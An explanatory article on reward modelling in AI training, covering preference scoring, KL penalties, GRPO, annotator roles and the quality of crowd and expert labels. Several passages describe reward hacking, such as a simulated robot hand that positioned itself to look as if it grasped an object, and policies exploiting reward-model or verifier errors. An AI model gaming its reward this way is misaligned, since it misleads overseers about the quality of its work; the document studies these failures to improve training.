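# Feedback Sources and Supervisor Quality in Reward Modelling for AI Training

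## How a judgement becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, receives a number called the *reward* for each one, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For some tasks, a designer can write a rule that sets the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, so a thermometer reading is enough to determine the reward. No instrument measures whether a summary is faithful or whether a reply helps an anxious person, so somebody or something has to judge the output. Training on those judgements also passes the judge's mistakes on to the AI system.

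Developers of large language models rely heavily on such judgements. A model first learns to continue text from the internet, then learns from examples how to follow instructions, and then learns from rewards. The source and reliability of those rewards therefore shape how the finished model behaves.

### Who supplies the reward

The model under training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for any prompt. Training changes these probabilities. A *supervisor* issues the judgement that becomes reward. It may be a person paid to compare two answers, or an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually following written instructions. It may also be a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether an output is correct, for instance by running tests on code. Designers sometimes add *shaping terms*, which are extra rewards, usually for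 intermediate progress, meant to make learning faster or safer.

A *reward model* is trained on supervisors' judgements so that it can score new outputs in their place. People confuse it with the AI judge because both are usually language models that evaluate outputs, but the judge applies instructions, while the reward model extrapolates from past judgements. One system can contain both. In Constitutional AI, an AI evaluator picks the better of two responses according to written principles, and the developers then either fit a reward model to those picks or train the policy on them directly.

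Most finished models have had several supervisors. Lambert describes OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT as three steps: training on about 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly against verifiers on reasoning problems and, in the last stage, added reward models fitted to preferences. Some 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, each with its own rewards, and then use them to teach a single final model. Lambert counts nine such teachers for Kimi K3.

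### From one comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, follows a single judgement from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The participant prefers GPT-4's answer.

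The training data contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but no numerical rating or reason for the choice. The record is the same whether the participant cared about the correct name, the length or the cautious tone.

To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by pairwise contests. Each output has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

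P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula also works in reverse. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99, so the score gap is about 1.

Reward scores learned from comparisons have no zero point. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −100 and −101. Because judges compare answers to the same prompt, the data also don't show whether an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another.

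The gap between two reward scores also reflects how often judges prefer one output, not how much better that output is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The evaluator always values type A outputs at 1. Type B outputs are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. B averages 4 even if every overlooked case counts as 0, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of about 0.4.

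Polling a hundred judges on every pair is impractical, and nobody can poll them in advance on outputs the policy has yet to produce, so developers train a reward model to predict the judgements. They typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small component that returns one number, the score. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes from the prompt and answer (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The training program does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is −ln sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser). The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. For a pair on which judges split 73 to 27, the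 total loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1, the same gap that the formula gave.

The reward model scores all pairs with the same weights, so training on the Ramaphosa comparison also changes the scores of answers that no participant saw, which is both why reward models are useful and one of their dangers.

### From scores to a changed policy

The next stage needs no new judgements. The training program repeatedly draws a prompt, has the policy produce one or more outputs, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In the standard setup, each complete output receives one reward.

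Casper and colleagues note that language models trained in this loop without any restraint often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, called the KL penalty after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty lowers the reward for an output that the policy has made more probable than it was under the starting model. If an output has become ten times as likely and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the program deducts 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from the reward. Training favours the change only if the output scores well enough to offset that deduction.

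The strength of the penalty, β, determines how strongly the policy acts on a judgement. Liu and colleagues show that the exact solution to the penalised problem is to multiply each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the total is 1. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the gap that came from a 73–27 split, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives the favoured answer 2.7 times as often as the other, which reproduces the split among the judges. At β = 0.1 the ratio is e^10, about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the answer that 27% of the judges preferred.

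The penalty's weight, β, varies in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a mathematical model, used 0.04. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a study of training against verifiers, many implementations now set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Omitting it is probably easier to justify when the reward comes from a check on the answer than from a fitted model, whose scores become unreliable far from its training data.

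### Advantages within a group

A raw reward of 1 says little until one knows what the policy usually gets on that prompt. Training algorithms therefore work with the *advantage*, how much better an output scored than could be expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times in that work), and the group supplies its own standard of comparison:

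advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a verifier scores four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size before taking the square root, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines it. Dividing by one less than the group size would give advantages of ±0.87, with the same signs.

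The method subtracts the group mean, so the lack of a zero point in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't matter. The subtraction also makes the effect of a verdict depend on the marks given to the other answers in the group. With marks of 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success receives +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) traces this weakness to prompts that are too easy or too hard and to policies whose answers have become too alike.

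A single wrong verdict likewise affects the updates for all four answers. If the verifier wrongly passes the second answer, the marks change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 0, 1, and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58. The training program now reinforces the bad answer, gives the two good answers a little over half the credit they had before, and pushes the remaining failure down harder than it should.

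The basic form of GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. If the policy reaches a correct result through a faulty step, training therefore reinforces that step as well. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step separately, which reduces the problem but requires many more judgements from the supervisor.

### Three places where error can enter

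Casper and colleagues sort the troubles of this pipeline by stage, and the sorting is useful because the remedies differ.

The supervisor's judgement can be wrong to begin with. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging two-dimensional pictures of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping. The evaluators honestly reported what they saw. A reward model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour, so only a better view or a better-informed judge could have helped.

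A reward model can also generalise wrongly when every label is right, because many different scoring rules fit the same data. If confident-sounding answers also tend to be correct, the model may learn to reward confidence rather than correctness. The PRISM comparison allows this kind of error, since correctness, length and caution all favoured the same answer. Separating these features takes more than extra labels of the same kind. It requires comparisons in which the features favour different answers, such as a long wrong answer against a short right one.

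The third is the policy's search for high scores. This search requires no intention, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, including outputs that scored well by mistake. Imagine a reward model that is accurate except on one output in a thousand, which it overrates by 5 points. Its average error is only 0.005, but a policy that samples 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of producing at least one of the overrated ones, and the update then makes outputs like it more common. Liu and colleagues make the general point that what matters is the reward model's error on the outputs that optimisation selects, and that good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that this error is small. Training past the point where higher scores still mean better outputs is called over-optimisation.

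Casper and colleagues class this last problem as a reward model problem, which is reasonable because a perfect reward model would leave nothing to exploit. Treating it separately is still useful, because the same flawed reward model can do little harm in a short, heavily penalised run and a great deal in a long one. A policy can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward was correct, if that goal coincided with the intended one during training.

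Not every pipeline has all three openings for error. When a program's result serves directly as the reward, there is no fitted model to generalise badly, though the program may still test for the wrong thing and the policy may still exploit gaps in its tests. Even in mathematics, where a program can check answers, developers can choose to train a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* labels answers by rule and then trains a reward model on those labels, which reintroduces the risk that the model generalises badly.

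Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is another way to train without a separate reward model. In the solution to the penalised problem, an output's reward depends on the log-ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, apart from a constant that cancels when two answers share a prompt. DPO replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with that log-ratio and trains the policy directly on the recorded preference pairs. The method is simpler to run, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it learns from the same preference data. If the PRISM participant had picked "Jacob Zuma", DPO would have trained the policy to favour that answer over the correct one.

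## What an annotator's judgement is supposed to represent

We can't measure an annotator's competence until we settle what standard makes her judgements right. When the question is who holds South Africa's presidency, the standard is fact, and a participant who picked "Jacob Zuma" would have been wrong. The standard is less clear when an annotator judges whether a joke is offensive. She might have misread what the company wants or what most people think. The decision might also have been hers to make, in which case she would not be wrong.

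In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rarely say what annotators' judgements are supposed to represent. He distinguishes three possible roles for annotators.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every output. A good annotator gives the answer the designers would have given. Designers who disagree with a label can change it, because the label is meant to match their view.

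In the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something the designers didn't know, so the designers need a reason to overrule them. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the authority model, annotators make the decision, and their answer gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken, much as a vote binds the legislators who lost it. Coyne thinks a group of annotators can acquire this authority if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound, but that a lone crowd worker doesn't have it. One objection is that the designers hire the annotators and write the questions. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them operate independently. This reply holds only where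 a company has given up the power to overrule its annotators, and an ordinary labelling contract presumably leaves that power in place.

Each role has consequences for how developers should run the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' labels, or with other annotators | One verdict per item |
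| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would the community find this offensive? | Neither comparison fits | The share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison fits | A fair voting rule, with majority rule as the default |

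Agreement among annotators is reassuring when a question has a single answer. A representative sample of a divided public should disagree, so removing the dissenters would make it less representative. Coyne also treats testing annotators against designers' labels as a clear sign of the extension model, which seems hasty. If the designers copied the correct doses from a pharmacology reference, the test would measure whether annotators know the doses.

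### Seven votes to three

Suppose ten annotators judge a joke, and seven call it offensive while three don't.

Under extension, the vote is a guess at what the designers would say. The label becomes "offensive", and the three dissenters count as noise. If a designer then reads the joke and finds it harmless, the label changes and the seven need retraining. Some evidence suggests that pooling votes improves the guess. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often its labellers chose the summary the researchers preferred. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Three labellers with independent errors would have reached 81%. The shortfall may mean that the labellers shared a view that the researchers didn't, or only that some pairs were close calls.

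If offensiveness were a plain fact, the vote would be evidence whose strength depends on how accurate the voters are. Suppose the odds start out even and each annotator is independently right 60% of the time. Each vote then shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a seven-to-three majority makes them 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, in favour of "offensive". But if the joke is in a dialect that only the three dissenters speak, and they are right 90% of the time, each of their votes shifts the odds by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Their combined factor is 9³ = 729, against 1.5⁷, or about 17, for the majority, so the odds are about 43 to 1 that the joke is harmless.

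If seven of ten annotators call a joke offensive, and their votes are treated as evidence about community opinion, then an estimated 70% of people find the joke offensive, and the reward model should learn 0.7 rather than "yes". Even if the developers drew the annotators at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the vote doesn't establish that a majority is offended. This reading also assumes that the annotators reported their own reactions. If they were asked whether *most people* would take offence, the 70% is the share of annotators who predicted that most people would, not an estimate of how many people are offended.

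If annotators have the authority to decide what the system may do, their vote settles the matter, provided they were asked that question. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. That defence weakens if the same people lose every time because they belong to a minority with a different sense of humour, and some weighting by group may then be fairer.

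Annotators asked only "Is this joke offensive?" can't tell which of these tasks they have. Some of the seven may be applying company policy and others their own taste, in which case the count combines answers to different questions. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree, though he offers no experiment and calls for research on it.

Coyne would treat offensiveness as a matter of community opinion. He would have the designers decide the model's tone, since the model is their product, and have people with relevant evidence judge whether a dose is correct. A representative group of the public would decide how the model should handle political controversies. Developers would therefore run a separate annotation process for each quality. That costs more, and Coyne admits that somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

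### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their annotators in very different ways in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, with 6 as a soft cut-off, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. During the project, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

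Coyne classes this as extension and quotes the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the original paper, that statement is part of a list of influences that also includes the labellers and the customers who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues add that they don't claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences. The screening is better evidence for Coyne's reading than the quotation is.

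Using annotators to extend the researchers' own judgement was already common practice. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent the labelling company about 100 comparisons of their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents disagreement between researchers and labellers as a mismatch that early teams tried to reduce, which makes sense only if the labels are meant to match the researchers' view.

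For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They picked out the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't filter workers by agreement, and later found that the workers' choices matched their own only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

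Coyne treats this as an example of the evidence model, because the researchers valued judgements other than their own and hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd". The label fits only loosely, because Bai and colleagues also wanted to test a training method, they chose spot-checks of writing partly because these were easy to do, and some 20 prolific workers are a small crowd. The 63% agreement between workers and researchers is a bad result under the extension model but an ambiguous one under the evidence model, since the workers may have noticed things the researchers missed or may have been careless. They were careless on one point that can be checked, often preferring answers with web links that didn't work, although the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful.

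### Whether one process can serve two standards

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority flatly inconsistent, because screening annotators for agreement with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't follow both the designers' opinion and an independent standard when the two differ. He finds evidence and authority easier to combine. For example, people can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

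He allows one exception, when the designers themselves want to track something else, such as whatever the community finds offensive. An annotator who reports the community's view is then also doing what the designers want.

Nearly any designer could claim this exception, so the stated aim alone can't show that a process is coherent. The screening must also fit that aim. Suppose designers sincerely want to track community opinion but reject annotators who agree with the designers' own labels less than 75% of the time. If those labels match community opinion on 90% of the test items, an annotator who reports community opinion perfectly scores 90% and passes. If they match on 70%, she scores 70% and fails, while someone who copies the designers' labels scores 100%. The designers can't tell which case they are in without a separate measure of community opinion.

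Coyne objects to two parts of InstructGPT's labeller screening, the sensitive-speech test and the question about cultural groups, and says that no workable mixture explains them. But his own exception seems to explain the question about groups. Ouyang and colleagues write that they wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so they were partly trying to track other people's views. The sensitive-speech test is harder to defend, because candidates were scored against the researchers' labels and could lose marks for noticing an insult that the researchers had missed.

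Coyne also faults Anthropic for discussing hard cases with its workers on Slack, which he thinks diluted their independent judgement. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so this criticism looks weaker.

The exception could be extended to authority, since a company may want whatever a random public panel decides. Coyne's account even requires such consent. Screening the panel for agreement with the company would still be incoherent, however much their opinions overlapped, because the filtered panel would no longer represent the public. A witness who passes a biased test, by contrast, may still be a good witness.

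### How a single score loses disagreement

When annotators' judgements are supposed to represent community opinion, the data should show how that opinion divides, such as a 70–30 split, but often they don't. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so a joke that divides the public is recorded as a simple yes or no. When several people vote, datasets typically keep only the majority's choice, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

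A reward model can learn the 70–30 split if developers keep it, but a policy trained with a weak KL penalty can still give the majority's answer almost every time.

The score gap also doesn't show who disagreed. If 100 prompts each divide people 70–30 and a policy always gives the majority's answer, the reward model's training data is the same whether the dissenters change from prompt to prompt or are the same people every time. When the dissenters change, everyone gets the answer they prefer about 70 times, whereas when they are always the same people, 70% of the public gets the answer it prefers on every prompt and 30% never does.

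### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with a small ensemble of weighted reward functions whose weights add up to 1. For any two answers A and B, the ensemble's support for A is the total weight of the functions that score A above B. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if that support equals the fraction of annotators who prefer A. The error is the squared difference between the support and that fraction, averaged over pairs.

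A single function that picks a winner gives one answer 100% support, so its squared error on a 70–30 pair is at least 0.3² = 0.09. Two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can match the split exactly. Three functions with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can match both 70–30 and 60–40 splits, depending on which functions agree.

The training procedure builds the ensemble one function at a time. Take a pair in which 70% of annotators prefer the answer without the joke:

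1. Collect several votes on each pair and keep the fraction, here 0.7.
2. Train a reward model so that the sigmoid of its score gap comes close to these fractions. It scores the answer without the joke higher, so an ensemble of one gives that answer a support of 1.
3. Subtract the ensemble's support from the fraction: 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.
4. Train another reward model to bring its own sigmoid as close as possible to this remainder. A sigmoid can't fall below 0, so on this pair training pushes the new model towards preferring the joke.
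5. Choose new weights for all the models to minimise the squared error, here 0.7 and 0.3. Repeat from step 3 until the error on held-out pairs stops falling.

Each reward function then trains its own policy. A product could show users answers from several policies, let them choose one, or pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights.

A fairly small ensemble is enough in principle. If one could draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair where a fraction p prefers A would be p(1 − p)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would keep this error to 0.01 or less. But nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The stepwise procedure is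 a practical substitute, but it has no guarantee.

Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on held-out prompts than any one function that picks winners could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models. This comparison favours the ensemble, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to the vote fractions can predict a 70% vote share by itself. They chose it because a policy trained with a weak penalty behaves almost as if it picked a winner, but they didn't train such policies. They checked only that the reward models in each ensemble ranked sampled answers differently. In one of the four datasets, the votes came from other models' scores rather than from people.

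The method also cannot identify a permanent minority, because it uses vote fractions without annotators' identities. Many different populations can produce the same fractions, including the two in the example of the 100 prompts, so a function with a weight of 0.3 may not represent any real group.

Matching the votes isn't always desirable either. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested subjects. The problem is clearer on questions of fact. If three in ten annotators approve a dangerous dose, a perfectly calibrated ensemble gives 30% of its weight to reward functions that prefer the dangerous answer.

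## Human supervisors: crowd workers, specialists and users

Developers use judgements from specialists, crowd workers and users. Whether these annotators approve an answer that recommends a dangerous drug dose depends partly on who they are. A pharmacist would probably notice the error. A crowd worker who earns a few cents per judgement may never have heard of the drug, and the patient who asked the question may prefer whichever answer is more soothing.

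*Crowd workers* do whatever labelling tasks a platform or contractor offers and need no background in the subject. *Specialists* get the work because of a qualification or job in a field such as medicine, law or programming. *Users* judge answers to their own questions while using the product.

| Group | What they know | What they see | What they earn money for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | General knowledge and the instructions | Somebody else's prompt, usually with two answers | Finished tasks or hours |
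| Specialists | A field | The same, and sometimes the scoring criteria, which they may correct | Hours, at a rate that depends on their expertise |
| Users | What they wanted, and sometimes whether the advice worked | Their own conversation, usually with one answer | Nothing |

The groups overlap. The "experts" in some datasets are crowd workers who passed a screening, and a doctor is an ordinary user when she asks a chatbot about her car.

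### Recruitment, pay and the move to specialists

Pay varies widely. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward model quality, paid three postgraduates $0.05 per judgement, or $9 an hour at the expected 20 seconds per judgement. American raters who work on Google's products through the contractor GlobalLogic earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, offered experts $250 an hour.

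Some raters only evaluate models and don't supervise their training. Google told the Guardian that its raters help measure how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. However, a union complaint covered by Fortune (2025) describes the work of about 1,800 GlobalLogic employees as rating, labelling and training. Even if Google's description is right, test scores can influence which model a company releases.

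Developers often buy labels from firms such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches, while the annotators are still learning what it wants, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers have to book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead. Buyers can't easily postpone the work, because comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training.

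The market is growing fast. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The news site bianet puts the firm's annualised gross revenue at roughly $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. These figures reflect strong demand for qualified people but don't measure how accurately those people judge.

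xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and calls its annotators "tutors", is the clearest case of a company replacing generalists with specialists. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reports that it laid off at least 500 of them in September 2025. The Decoder reported that this was about a third of the annotation team and that staff had taken skills tests shortly beforehand. xAI said in an email that it no longer needed most generalist positions, and promised in a public post to expand its specialist team tenfold in fields such as finance and medicine. Entrepreneur's *Xai Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes both. The expansion may since have stalled. A short market-news item, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026), reports a hiring pause by June 2026.

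One possible reason for the shift is that reward models often already judge better than non-experts, so only the best labels can improve them, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues. If a reward model is right 80% of the time and a crowd worker 70%, replacing the model's labels with the worker's wherever they differ makes the labels less accurate. But crowd labels can still be useful for training, because a model fitted to many of them can average out individual errors and become more accurate than any one labeller.

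Specialists increasingly write or correct *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to score an output. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a medical dataset of 7,034 examples by having clinicians correct rubrics drafted by a language model. The researchers then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles and used those to produce rubrics for new questions. A clinician's correction can therefore affect rewards on questions the clinician never saw. The resulting model scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a medical test, ahead of larger models including DeepSeek-R1. That comparison doesn't show how much the clinicians contributed, because the models differ in many other ways.

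Starting from a machine's draft may also influence the person who corrects it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled subjective material, those who saw a language model's suggested labels worked no faster, but they felt more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The experiment did not test whether physicians defer as readily to a drafted rubric, but it gives a reason to have some clinicians write theirs from scratch and compare the results.

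### Working conditions and label quality

Workers describe conditions that would make careful judgement difficult. A communications specialist told bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed per task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. In a survey by the CWA, an American union, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. A worker on Google's products had made a similar complaint earlier, telling Fortune (2023) that an automated system flagged people for taking their time.

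Workers may not be paid for learning the instructions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites 2022 interviews in which platform workers in the Global South reported working an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the organisation that workers generally train themselves in their own time.

These conditions plausibly produce worse labels. An annotator who loses her pay if she runs over time has a reason to guess a dose rather than look it up, and one who isn't paid to study a long rubric has a reason to skim it. In a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, US legislators warned that poor conditions may undermine the accuracy of AI systems. But the survey and the interviews record what workers experienced, and don't compare labels made under good and bad conditions or the models trained on them.

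A controlled experiment on a related task gives firmer evidence about time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people with too little. Participants who had enough time and could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, against 44.3% for those without one. The participants weren't annotators, but checking an answer requires similar skills. The lower score among those with a language model also supports the steps that labelling firms took to stop annotators from using language models when labelling *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset.

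Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Finishing in 108 seconds means reading more than 550 words a minute, without counting the time needed to rate the stories on six qualities. The researchers kept the fastest annotator's work because this person was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. This is a reasonable defence, but a steady pace doesn't rule out skimming every story.

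Hidden test questions measure care more directly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each worker judged nine pairs, including two with known answers, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both right. Workers who did well on these two also tended to do better on the other seven. The researchers had chosen those seven because a reward model was over 90% sure of the answer, so the results show that the method can detect inattention on clear cases. A careful worker who can't recognise a subtle medical error might still pass every check.

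### Expert labels against crowd labels

If specialists cost many times more than crowd workers, it matters how much their labels improve a reward model. Researchers could test this directly by having both groups label the same outputs, training one reward model on each set of labels, and comparing the results. Such tests appear to be very rare, and many of the recruiting firms' claims about expert data have no published comparison to support them.

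*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers' labels with experts' labels in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

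The 9.2% doesn't by itself show that expertise matters. Suppose all four annotators come from a single population in which 80% prefer answer A. Any two of them both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. Among cases where both pairs are unanimous, the pairs pick opposite winners about 11% of the time, even though all four annotators are equally expert. Ordinary differences between individuals could therefore account for a rate like Jha's. Comparing Jha's rate with the rate between two randomly chosen groups of experts would help separate the two explanations, but this requires more than two experts per item.

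Averaging can also hide disagreements over single answers. Jha ranked six language models using expert labels and then crowd labels, and got the same order. He estimates that with ten models, changing the annotators would alter the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is weak evidence of what it would learn. Jha suspects that the choice of annotators affects reward models too, but didn't train any.

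*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained two copies of the same language model to do medical calculations, changing only the labels that determined the reward. One run used a benchmark's original labels, and the other used labels recomputed under physicians' oversight. Both models were then tested on 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves. Repeating this design with crowd and expert preferences would isolate the value of expertise. With only 50 cases, though, the 95% margin of error on each score is about 14 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

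Who gives better labels also depends on what the labels are for. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), answers written by physicians got a perfect 5.0 from physicians on all three measures, but only 2.1 to 2.5 from patients on their own measures. A perfect score with no variation suggests a ceiling or a fixed reference point, so the size of the gap means little. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study with five physicians and ten laypeople, found that the ChatGPT answers the physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. A developer who wants answers to be both accurate and understandable needs ratings from both groups, because physicians are better judges of accuracy and laypeople are better judges of whether they understood.

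Experts in the same field also sometimes disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health professionals disagreed about AI responses because they held different clinical philosophies. *ProMedical* (2026), a medical training project with ten licensed physicians, brought in a third senior physician to settle disagreements between two physicians and recorded the result as the expert consensus. This works well when one of the two is mistaken about a dose, but it hides a real division in the profession when they disagree about how directly a therapist should challenge a patient.

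### Comparisons, ratings, corrections and critiques

Whoever the supervisor is, developers usually ask for a comparison of two answers. The annotator often gets a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes without an option for ties. Lambert notes that developers may then discard the strength of the preference and train only on which answer was preferred. A comparison can't show that both answers are bad, so a reward model may learn to prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers.

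A rating scores each answer separately, say 2 out of 5, so it can record that both answers are bad. But an annotator's standard can drift over the week, so that a 2 on Friday means something different from a 2 on Monday. In *Elephant in the Room*, annotators went back over all their scores at the end to check for this. Asking a narrower question can also help. Coyne describes how DeepMind's researchers asked annotators in 2022 whether an answer broke a particular rule, such as a ban on financial advice.

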